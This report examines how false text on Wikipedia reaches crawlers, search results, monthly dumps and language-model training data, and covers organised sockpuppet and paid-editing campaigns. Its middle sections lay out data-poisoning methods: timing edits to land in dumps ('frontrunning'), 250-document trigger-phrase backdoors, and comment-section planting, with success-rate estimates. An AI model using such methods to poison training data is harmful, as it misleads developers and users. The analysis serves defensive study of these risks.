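A chatbot that searches the web to answer a user's question tends to open pages that rank well, as a person would. But crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk, visit any address, including those of less popular pages, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. A cache, a nearby store of frequently read pages, often serves human requests, while bot requests more often go through to the main data centre. This helps explain why bots make 35% of page views but account for 65% of the most expensive traffic.

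A full copy of the site includes little-read articles as well as famous ones, so a hoax that three people a day read is about as likely to end up in it as a false sentence in a famous article. A crawler's exposure therefore depends on the share of articles that contain false text, which Cobb counted as 2 in 100, rather than the share of human views. This difference could explain why Cobb's figure is higher than the 0.67% of views that Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated were damaged in October 2006, but the two studies also defined damage differently, and Priedhorsky and colleagues excluded damage that nobody had repaired.

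### Copies that outlast the correction

Keeping old copies doesn't increase exposure on average if the copying happens at random times. In the lighthouse example, a company that copies the article every 30 days has a 1 in 120 chance of copying the six-hour falsehood, and then keeps it for 30 days. The expected time in its database is therefore 30/120 of a day, or six hours, the same as on the live page.

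Software that fetches Wikipedia pages because they have just changed will pick up more short-lived vandalism than software that copies pages at random times. The vandalism stays in the copy until the software fetches the reverted page.

flyingpenguin's *Wikipedia Vandalism on "Black Tom" Entry* (2022) describes crude vandalism to the Wikipedia article on a 1916 explosion in the United States. The vandalised version dates from 00:13 on 20 February 2022, and an editor had restored the article by 00:19. Twelve days later, on 4 March, the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant still displayed the vandalised text, but Google and Bing did not.

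A search engine that copied the page once every 12 days, at random, would have had about a 1 in 2,900 chance of copying an edit that lasted six minutes. But Wikipedia has many short-lived edits. Priedhorsky and colleagues counted 2.1 million incidents, and if each had lasted six minutes, the same odds would have produced about 700 copies. The case shows that a brief edit can remain in a search engine long after it is removed from Wikipedia, but the blogger reported it because it was unusual, so it isn't evidence of how common this is.

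In a better-known case, the information panel that Google displayed for the California Republican Party in May 2018 listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. According to Engadget's *Google search showed 'Nazism' as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), Google blamed vandalism of a public source such as Wikipedia that had got past its checks. Google removed the label after a journalist asked about it, but said its systems would have corrected the panel anyway once they processed the removal from Wikipedia.

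Reports differ on which edit Google had copied. NDTV's *Google Blames Wikipedia for Linking California GOP to Nazism* describes two. An anonymous user made the first on 24 May, and another editor reversed it a week later. The second came on 31 May and lasted a minute. Poynter (2018) suggested that Google had copied the page during a brief edit on 31 May. But a copy made at a random moment is about 10,000 times as likely to catch an edit that lasts a week as one that lasts a minute, so the first edit is the more likely source unless the second prompted Google's software to fetch the page.

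The Wikimedia Foundation also told Engadget that readers could not see the vandalism in the text of the article. Readers of the page therefore had little chance of noticing it, but Google's software read it and showed it to a much larger audience. The panel may also have helped to get the vandalism removed, since an editor reversed the first edit at about the time reporters noticed the panel, though it is unclear from the reports which happened first.

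### More machines, fewer people

These cases raise a broader worry that machine reading increases exposure to false text without adding anyone who might correct it. If AI answers also keep people away from Wikipedia, fewer people may notice errors. There is good evidence for the increase in exposure, but much weaker evidence for a loss of people who correct errors.

Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) reports that bots make about 35% of all visits to Wikipedia, and that human views fell by 8% in 2025 and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. The 12.4 billion human views in May 2026 were the lowest monthly figure since current records began in 2015. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* reports more than 88 billion bot views in 2025.

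If bots account for 35% of page views, there are about 54 bot views for every 100 human ones. This ratio does not measure how many more people see false text, because many of these bots are unrelated to AI answers, and a single fetch may reach nobody or supply answers to thousands of people. The bot share is also not rising as quickly as the worry implies, since The Signpost published the same 35% figure in April 2025. The real share could be higher than the official one because some bots imitate people. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025) describes an apparent surge of visitors from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to be bots.

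AI answers caused at least some of the decline in Wikipedia's human readers. Google made AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions. From the five months before the May 2024 change to the eight months after it, average monthly visits fell by 15.7% for the English articles and by 10.8% for the German ones. This is a drop of about 5.5% in English visits relative to German visits (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). A comparison with French articles gave 4.8%.

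That amounts to roughly 100 million lost visits a month. The effect was probably larger for searches that displayed a summary, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google did not display a summary for every search. Seasonal changes and other causes may have contributed to the fall shared by both languages, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole decline to AI Overviews.

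Very few Wikipedia readers edit. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that the site has 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. The Foundation also warns that new volunteers are not replacing the most active administrators and other experienced editors quickly enough.

But the number of editors has not followed the number of readers in the past. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, found that the number of people editing English Wikipedia's articles each month has fallen by about 69% from its peak. Priedhorsky and colleagues counted about 100 million article requests a day around 2007, when edit counts peaked. Pew's figures imply that English Wikipedia has averaged about 250 million human views a day over the past decade. Readership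 more than doubled while the number of active editors fell, mostly before chatbots existed.

Reeves and colleagues also looked for a change in editing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found immediate drops in editing on policy pages, relative to articles, but little sign of a lasting change in trend. This is weaker evidence against a decline in editing than it sounds, because they used article editing as the baseline and so couldn't detect a fall in article editing itself, which is where people correct false text. They also left out edits by people without accounts, many of whom are probably readers who fix one thing and leave.

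A decline in readers would mainly delay the corrections that are already slow. Cobb attributed the fastest corrections to volunteers who watch the list of recent changes, and the slower ones to readers and editors who come across the damage by chance. The volunteers can work just as quickly when fewer people read the articles. The slow cases account for nearly all the false text that is live at a random moment.

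If people discover long-lived falsehoods at a rate proportional to human views, an 11.7% fall in views would make these falsehoods last about 13% longer on average (1 / 0.883 = 1.13), and the number live at any given time would eventually rise by nearly as much. The increase would probably be smaller, because traffic and discovery were only weakly linked in Kumar and colleagues' data. Losing experienced editors could do more damage than losing readers, because the most active 1% of editors now make a larger share of article edits than they used to.

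## False text in snapshots and training data

Volunteers can correct a live Wikipedia article, but their corrections don't change snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation has already published. If the export program copied the lighthouse article before the revert, that month's file will always contain the 1962 closure.

Datasets built from that file also contain the sentence, and people may use them for years. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, and all of the text in WikiText, a popular research dataset. WikiText came out in 2016, and researchers were still training models on it in 2026.

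Most short-lived vandalism never gets into a snapshot. With one export a month, an edit made at a random time and reverted five minutes later has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of being copied. Cobb's longest-lasting corrected case would have been in three or four monthly snapshots in a row.

### The 6.5% estimate

Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can time an edit to get it into a snapshot, which they call frontrunning. In 2023, the export program started on published dates and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article. False text added shortly before then has to last only until the program has copied the page, because a later revert doesn't change the snapshot.

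"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" models how often false text would enter a snapshot of English Wikipedia if someone made one edit to each article. An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot program has copied the article, or so early that an editor reverts it before the program arrives. Aiming for an earlier time reduces the first risk but increases the second. The researchers estimated each article's chance of avoiding both and averaged the results. With the best compromise on timing, 6.5% of the edits would have ended up in the snapshot.

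The 6.5% figure is the success rate for attempted edits, so a single edit has about a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding. It does not mean that 6.5% of a snapshot is false, because nobody could edit every article in a day.

The estimate depends more on how well an attacker can guess the copying time than on how quickly editors work. An attacker who knew the exact time would almost always succeed, even if editors needed only five minutes to revert the edit. The researchers could predict the time only to within about an hour, and their model counted any edit that might have come too late as a failure. A careful attacker's true success rate could therefore have been higher than the estimate.

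Other simplifications make the figure too high. The researchers made no edits, so they never tested the model against real administrators. They ignored account blocks and limits on how fast one account can edit, and they acknowledge that these would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5% across the site. They also chose the best timing after seeing the data. But they allowed only one attempt per article, while someone interested in a single article could keep restoring the text, as Fitzgerald did with the invented Jarre quotation.

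The model uses the revert times of ordinary edits. Plausible falsehoods like those Magnus and Kohs planted tend to last much longer, and many of Kohs's would have reached a monthly snapshot regardless of when he inserted them. Frontrunning mainly increases the risk from text that editors would otherwise have caught quickly.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were higher than the English rate. The researchers attribute the higher rates mainly to timing, not to slower editors. A small Wikipedia takes less time to export and changes less between exports, so its copying times are easier to predict. The low rates for sites with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, may understate the risk. The researchers could not work out past copying times for these sites very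 closely, so their cautious method produced a very low figure.

Captured text may also matter more in these languages, because developers have less text from other sources to train on. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Changes to the exports since 2023

The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's own researchers acknowledged it. The export process has changed since then, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, the Foundation decided to publish files from a new export system alongside the old ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The Foundation also stopped the mid-month exports, so there is now one snapshot a month instead of two.

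The old program copied English Wikipedia page by page, which took nearly a day. The new system exports from internal tables that hold copies of the pages, so its files don't depend on the page-by-page copying that the 6.5% estimate assumed. A live feed of edits supplies these tables, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes a plan to compare them with the main database daily and monthly to find revisions the feed missed. The table of current page versions is refreshed daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.

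But the old program is still running. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page recommends the new exports, but an engineer wrote in the January discussion that there was no plan to remove the older file of current articles and templates. That file is well suited to training a language model because it leaves out discussion pages and old revisions.

The engineers recommended the new files because they are more stable. When discussing the change, they did not mention copying articles in random order or holding edits back for review, the two defences Carlini and colleagues had proposed. Ending the mid-month exports halves the number of opportunities for frontrunning, but each snapshot now remains the newest for longer. The 6.5% estimate applies only to the old program, and estimating the risk for the new files would require measuring how predictable their timing is.

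Some developers use Wikimedia Enterprise's bulk copies or stream of changes instead of the public files. Each customer chooses when to take a bulk copy, and outsiders can't easily find out when that was. A developer who follows the stream until training begins can also drop every falsehood that editors have removed by then.

### Backdoors and beliefs

The strongest evidence that a small amount of text can change a large model comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training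 set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

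In two related experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In the first, a trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the second, the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples in that set from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

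Souly and colleagues tested only simple, easily measured behaviours. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Whether 250 false sentences can change what a model says about a lighthouse should depend on how many true ones contradict them. The trigger-phrase result does not settle this, because a trigger phrase is rare or absent in the rest of the training text, so the clean documents do not contradict what the poisoned ones teach. This is probably why adding more clean documents had so little effect. But if other documents describe the lighthouse as working, each of them pushes the model away from the 1962 closure. For a famous subject with thousands of correct mentions, 250 false ones may do little.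 For a subject that only Wikipedia covers, there may be nothing to contradict a single false sentence captured in a snapshot, though a model may also learn nothing from a sentence that appears only once in its training data.

Wikipedia would also be an awkward place to plant this kind of backdoor. At a success rate of 6.5%, it would take about 3,800 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot. Each edit would add a strange phrase followed by nonsense, which is the sort of vandalism editors remove fastest.

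### What survives crawling and filtering

Most training text comes from other websites, and developers discard much of it before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through if somebody posted it in the comment sections of ordinary web pages. Their measure, HalfLife, is the probability that an attempt to plant text on a random page puts that text into the final training set. It is the product of three probabilities:

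- The page has to accept outside text. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.
- The comment has to survive when software converts the page to plain text. In simulations, 71.9% of comments did.
- The page has to pass the filters that remove low-quality and non-English text. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages did.

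Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, or 1 in 750 (the paper's introduction has 0.15%). Getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would therefore take roughly 190,000 comments, which automated software could post.

The filters removed most of the pages, whether or not the comments were planted. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived. Ordinary data cleaning may therefore protect better against crude backdoors than against plausible claims.

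Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. The comparison overstates the danger of comments, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to affect 0.13% of them. For a single attempt, Wikipedia is probably the easier target. Almost anyone can edit most of its articles, and its text should do well in quality filtering, since developers often train filters to favour pages that resemble Wikipedia. If every captured article passed the filters, one well-timed edit would be about 50 times as likely to reach the training set as one attempted comment (6.5% against 0.13%).

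Wikipedia's small share of training data limits the total damage, though estimates of that share differ. Souly and colleagues repeat an estimate that frontrunning could poison about 0.27% of the original Dolma, which implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of the dataset. Using Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the same attack would affect about 0.004% of the documents. The two figures refer to different versions of Dolma, and one measures text while the other counts documents, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of about 60.

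In HalfLife, Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, and some of the sites they counted may block automated posting. They also tested only the Dolma 3 filters, and other developers' filters may let through more or fewer comments.

To test how surviving text affects a model, the researchers trained five small models on web text that included short passages favouring one competitor over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped names, and recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the version the attacker would prefer. Models trained without the planted passages did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, when the passages made up 0.1% of the training text. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of helpful conversation,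 included no poisoned text.

| Parameters | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, especially in the two larger models. When the planted passages were more like ordinary prose, without labels such as "Q" and "A", the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning.

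At the lowest dose, 0.001%, Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of planted text, which raised the preference by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after it. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained slightly less text, about 420,000 tokens, but produced a reliable backdoor in a model ten times as large. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast supports treating backdoors and beliefs as separate problems.

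These results don't show that instruction tuning protects the models behind today's chatbots, which have far more than 1.3 billion parameters. A preference for one brand is also not quite the same as a false fact, and the researchers measured the probabilities of prepared sentences rather than the answers users would see.

### When the edits are accurate

Editors have little reason to remove an accurate, well-sourced sentence, so it can appear in every later snapshot, whenever it was added. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. It concludes that the group's 125 edits on 115 pages have already shaped how the leading language models handle animal welfare.

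The edits are advocacy within Wikipedia's rules, and they would also be poisoning if the volunteers made them to influence AI systems. Brazilek and colleagues recommend Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence those systems.

The study's best-known result comes from data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which documents contribute to a model's predictions. The method used here compares the parameter changes that would help the model predict a document with those that would help it predict a query, and scores the document higher the more alike they are. The researchers scored 72 sections of Wikipedia articles with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Half were animal-welfare sections that the group had edited, and the rest came from the same articles but covered topics such as company history or store locations.

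For 80 queries about animal welfare, the group's sections took 68% of the top five places. For 90 other queries about the same companies and people, they took 52%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

The 68% comes from a comparison of 36 sections from 31 pages, not all 125 edits, and the group's text competed with only 36 other sections, not with the rest of Wikipedia. On a question about hens, a section about caged hens would probably score higher than one about store locations no matter who wrote it. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that future work compare the edits with other people's writing on animal welfare. The scores also don't depend on whether Llama 3.1's training data included the edits.

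In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random passages from WikiText. They estimated how much worse the model would predict each query if a given document were left out of the fine-tuning. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for animal-welfare queries came from the group, compared with four to six of the ten for the other queries. This test comes closer to measuring cause and effect, but its comparison is even less demanding because the WikiText passages weren't about the same companies.

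In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the group's text and another on the WikiText passages. The first copy was 32% better at predicting animal-welfare text. The paper's summary calls this text "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it, but the methods section seems to describe a test on the same sections used for training. If so, the result shows little more than that a model gets better at predicting text it has trained on.

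The researchers acknowledge that they measured how well models predict text, not what chatbots tell people. Their claim about leading models rests on an argument that a larger training set would not dilute the effect much. They compare about 1 trillion training tokens for their small model with 15 trillion for a leading one, account for developers often repeating Wikipedia text during training, and conclude that the effect would be two to five times weaker in the leading model.

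But the response measured in the small model came from fine-tuning it on a set in which half the documents were the group's. If the 118 sections average 500 tokens and a leading model is trained on each of them nine times, they make up about 1 in 28 million of its training tokens. The researchers allow for far less dilution than that. They also argue that news reports and press releases containing the same facts would reinforce the edits. This may be true, but a model could then have learned the facts without the edits.

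Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, which supplied its own editing records, and the researchers disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations. These connections don't make the measurements wrong, but they are a reason to check the step from the measurements to the conclusion, which is the weakest part of the study. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on Wikipedia text with the 125 edits and once without them, and compare how the two versions answer ordinary questions.

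## Sockpuppets and organised editing campaigns

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians add accurate sentences and follow Wikipedia's rules. Other groups hide who they are, who pays them or how few of them there are. Their text can last for months or years because it looks like the work of ordinary editors. Most of these groups wanted publicity or political advantage among human readers, but their campaigns are the closest recorded parallel on Wikipedia to an organised attempt to poison AI sources.

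### Sockpuppets, allies and paid editors

*How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's data list almost 28,000 "sockmasters", or people who have run sockpuppets.

Several other arrangements can produce the same edits:

| Arrangement | Who edits | What other editors don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sockpuppetry | One person or team with several accounts | That the accounts belong together |
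| Recruited allies | Real people, each with their own account | That somebody asked them to come |
| Undisclosed paid editing | Anyone working for a client or employer | Who is paying |
| Capture of a wiki | The administrators | Possibly nothing, but they risk a block if they object |
| Open advocacy | People who declare their interest | Nothing important |

The categories overlap, since a PR firm that runs hundreds of accounts belongs in two of them. In 2020, French Wikipedia shut down more than 200 accounts for undisclosed paid editing (The Signpost, *News and notes*, 2020). About 80 were thought to belong to several PR firms. The other 120 probably belonged to companies' own publicity staff who only wanted to edit the article about their employer. A search for linked accounts would not find an employee who has only one account.

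The same is true of recruited allies. In June 2026, Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had tried to recruit his followers to help change its rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, a Wikipedia editor since its first year, argues on Techdirt that his proposed project was allowed, but that the way he pursued it broke rules meant to keep discussions fair.

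### What coordination buys

Wikipedia's editors settle most disputes by discussion. The better argument is supposed to win, but the number of people on each side also influences the outcome, especially when few take part. If three editors want to remove a passage and one wants to keep it, the passage will probably be removed. But if that one editor uses four accounts, someone new to the discussion sees what look like four people in favour of keeping it and three against.

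Extra accounts also make it easier to restore deleted text. English Wikipedia normally forbids a person to revert a page more than three times in 24 hours, but someone can hide a breach of this limit by spreading the reverts across several accounts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of going unnoticed, at least one of five would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The real advantage is smaller, because an editor who has removed a sentence once will probably watch for it, and administrators can protect the page.

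New accounts attract suspicion and have fewer rights. An organised group can give its accounts a history of harmless edits, so they look established by the time the group needs them. If an account gains the right to approve new articles, the group can use it to approve its own articles.

Money gives a group a reason to keep editing. Gregory Kohs, who later planted falsehoods in 30 articles, offered in 2006 to write Wikipedia articles for companies for between $49 and $99. Wiki-PR, an American company founded in 2011, charged about $500 at first and $2,000 or more by 2013, according to The Signpost's *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013). An anonymous post on a jobs website said Wiki-PR paid its writers $9 an hour, so 40 hours of writing would cost the company $360.

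Wiki-PR also charged $99 a month to police changes to a finished article. A monthly fee gives a firm a reason to keep checking the page for as long as the client pays, whereas a prankster may lose interest after a day.

### Two businesses that sold articles

Wiki-PR created, edited or maintained several thousand articles for paying clients. Volunteers linked 323 accounts to it and suspected another 84. Its freelancers worked from many places and often changed their IP addresses, which made it harder to show that the accounts were connected. They also published new articles in a way that bypassed part of the usual review.

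An anonymous source told The Signpost that more than 12,000 articles might be involved. Wiki-PR claimed in its advertising to have "over 12,000 people and companies" as customers, so the source's figure may have come from that advertising.

Volunteers had already found the accounts when Simon Owens, a journalist at the Daily Dot, emailed a few dozen companies whose articles the accounts had created. The four that replied all said they had hired Wiki-PR. They were unhappy with the service and said they had not known that Wiki-PR was breaking Wikipedia's rules. Wiki-PR did not respond to The Signpost's telephone enquiry.

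By 21 October 2013, editors had blocked or banned more than 250 accounts, according to a statement by Sue Gardner, then the Wikimedia Foundation's director, in Price's *Wikimedia Foundation Executive Director Releases Response to Reports of Paid Advocacy Editing* (2013). infoDOCKET's *End It! Wikimedia Sends Cease and Desist Letter* (2013) reports that a month later the Foundation's lawyers told the company to stop editing until it met the community's conditions.

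The Orangemoody group, which editors named after the first account they found, turned article writing into something close to a protection racket. The Signpost's *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015) describes how it worked:

- The group looked through drafts that Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected and picked subjects that might pay.
- Some accounts improved the drafts. The group then contacted the person or company concerned, posing as experienced editors, and offered to publish the article for a fee.
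- After payment, other accounts published the article, and one of them marked it as reviewed so that patrollers would pass over it.
- Later, the group asked for a monthly fee, $30 in the confirmed cases, to protect the article from vandalism and deletion.

In several cases, the group's own accounts successfully asked administrators to delete pages. Investigators suspected the group did this to persuade other clients to pay.

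The scheme collapsed because clients complained. Some left anonymous comments in deletion discussions, and others wrote to Wikipedia's email help service or to individual administrators. When volunteers and Foundation staff put the complaints together, they found 381 accounts and blocked them all at once. They also deleted almost all the articles, partly to stop further demands on their subjects. The Foundation counted 210 deleted articles, according to *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015), while The Signpost reported 254.

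Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015) reports that the investigators' evidence ran from April to August 2015, but that they suspected the campaign had started earlier. The headline swaps two digits of the total number of accounts. Nobody caught the operator. The Signpost's writers thought that a less greedy operator might have stayed hidden, and in 2024 The Signpost was still warning readers about similar scams.

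### Two campaigns that lasted a decade

By late 2024, David Woodard, a relatively obscure American artist, had Wikipedia articles in more languages than any other subject. Grnrchst (2025), in *The article in the most languages*, went through all 335 articles about him and found only six that established editors had created on their own initiative. Nearly all the rest seemed to come from a network of up to 200 accounts, along with many logged-out edits made through proxies, which hide where a person is connecting from.

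An account called Swmmng created at least 92 of the articles between August 2017 and March 2019. Most were short and probably machine-translated. On 11 March 2019, another editor asked Swmmng about them, and new articles almost stopped appearing.

The Woodard campaign resumed in 2021 in a form that was harder to notice. Between December 2021 and June 2025, 183 more articles about Woodard appeared, each in a different language and from a different account. Each account made dozens of small edits to unrelated pages, created its Woodard article, made about a dozen more small edits and then stopped editing. The network also added Woodard's name to at least 93 other articles on English Wikipedia, including the ones on pliers and the brown pelican.

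Some local editors objected. Editors on Italian Wikipedia deleted the article and kept it deleted when an account tried to restore it. A Polish editor moved a garbled version out of public view, but another account recreated it within a week. Editors in either language had little reason to check hundreds of others. The network finally attracted attention because it had spread to so many languages.

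After Grnrchst posted a preliminary report, the volunteers who look after smaller Wikipedias deleted 235 articles. Local communities removed most of the others, and 20 remained a month after the full report. A sockpuppet investigation confirmed that the accounts were connected. Grnrchst suspected that Woodard or someone close to him was using them, but the connection does not prove this.

The Woodard network existed mostly to publicise a real person, whereas Zhemao, an editor on Chinese Wikipedia, invented history. From 2012 to 2022, Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles on medieval Russia, with made-up wars, people and places, and used several sockpuppets to support the main account. The articles agreed with one another, so a reader who followed the links between them would find apparent confirmation.

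The novelist Yifan exposed them in 2022 after reading about a silver mine that had never existed. Russian speakers checked the references and found that they did not support the story. Administrators then blocked the accounts, and editors began removing the articles.

### Clients and candidates

Small changes to existing articles are harder to find than 200 new articles. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British newsroom, reported that the London PR firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit its clients' articles without disclosing it. TBIJ's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* says the edits benefited the state of Qatar, a factional Libyan government and a billion-dollar philanthropy project.

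The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024, and a firm called Web3 Consulting made many of those up to 2021, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, a summary of the Guardian's report. Portland denied a relationship with that firm and told the Guardian it had a policy of strictly following all social media platforms' guidelines.

The journalist Claire Wilmot had sources who described the arrangement, and she told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's public records provided a "huge body of evidence" for checking what they said. The records had been open to everyone throughout those years, but there had been no reason to look at those particular edits together.

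The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its Green Revolution* (2026) reports that after the story came out, editors reverted the Wikipedia article on AGRA, an organisation that promotes a "green revolution" in African farming. *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher there, who had told TBIJ that small edits are effective because they are "hardly noticeable", whereas blatant changes are easy to identify.

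A much shorter campaign took place before the November 2026 US midterm elections. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes 13 accounts that administrators blocked for sockpuppetry. In the ten weeks before the vote, nine of them made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive races, mostly the pages of candidates in five Republican-held districts.

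On 21 September, one account rewrote the section on the political positions of Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate in Arizona. It removed a description of him as a moderate and added that he had appeared at a socialist organisation's 2019 health care panel and had previously supported a public health insurance plan. A week later, it added that his opponents had called him a socialist. These changes matched the Republican campaign against him, but that does not show who made them.

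The new text stayed in some form until an administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October, and by then the page had received about 10,800 views. Much of the slant came from what the account chose to include and leave out, so someone checking each new sentence against its source could have approved them all without noticing the slant.

The accounts' behaviour helped expose them. Some shared devices and locations, and others tried to restore text within minutes or hours after an earlier account that had done the same was blocked.

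### When administrators are the problem

All these groups had to get past other editors, but on Croatian Wikipedia a group of nationalist administrators controlled the blocking and protection tools. Editors who tried to remove biased passages reported harassment and were quickly and permanently blocked. By 2013, a Facebook page was exposing some of the articles, and Croatia's education minister had told pupils and students not to use the site.

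Several editors tried and failed to take control from the group, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The Wikimedia Foundation intervened in 2020, after it emerged that an administrator called Kubura had used sockpuppets to influence discussions and elections for positions on the site.

A discussion open to editors from all Wikimedia projects led to a global ban on Kubura in November 2020. According to Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, the discussion found that administrators led by Kubura had inserted disinformation and used sockpuppets and other abusive tactics. The Foundation then published *The Case of the Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), a report by an outside expert who was kept anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. Smallbones describes the case as a decade-old "project capture" that may now be over.

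This is the best-supported case of political takeover, because it led to both a community ruling and an outside report. The evidence for similar claims elsewhere is thinner. In 2026, the Foundation banned accounts linked to Serbian Wikipedia without publishing its reasons, as is its usual practice. According to The Signpost, the bans were probably related to a controversy over coordinated nationalist editing. Wikimedia Serbia, which supports the site locally, had no information about how the bans came about. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether the banned editors did what critics of the site allege.

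EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, claims that Kremlin-aligned actors are running coordinated edit wars to rewrite history. An edit war is a dispute in which people keep undoing each other's changes. Volunteers who sincerely share a view would leave much the same pattern of edits as people acting on orders, so an investigator needs further evidence to show coordination, such as shared devices, leaked messages or payments.

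Sanger argues that blocks for suspected sockpuppetry are sometimes mistaken, and found that 47% of a sample of 10,000 blocks from June 2025 had no end date. He accepts that most people with such blocks are nuisances. The 47% covers blocks of every kind, including those for vandalism and advertising, so it does not show how often administrators wrongly accuse someone of running sockpuppets. Some wrong accusations seem unavoidable, since two people who agree and edit at the same hours can look like one person.

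### Why this text lasts longer

Cobb's typical case of vandalism lasted about five minutes. The organised campaigns ran for anywhere from weeks to more than ten years, but these durations don't measure how long their text survived, because an article created in the last week of a long campaign may stay up for only a few days.

Grnrchst's dates give a rough estimate of how long 275 of the Woodard articles stayed up. On average, the 92 by Swmmng appeared about seven years before the deletions of mid-2025, and the 183 later ones about 22 months before. If all of them stayed up until then, they lasted about three and a half years on average, long enough to be in more than 40 monthly snapshots. On the same assumption, Orangemoody's articles lasted about two and a half months on average if they were created at a steady pace from April to August.

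Even the shortest campaign, which kept rewritten text on Amish Shah's page for 17 days, lasted long enough that the text could have reached stored copies. A company that copied the page once a month, at a random moment, would have had a 57% chance of capturing the rewritten version.

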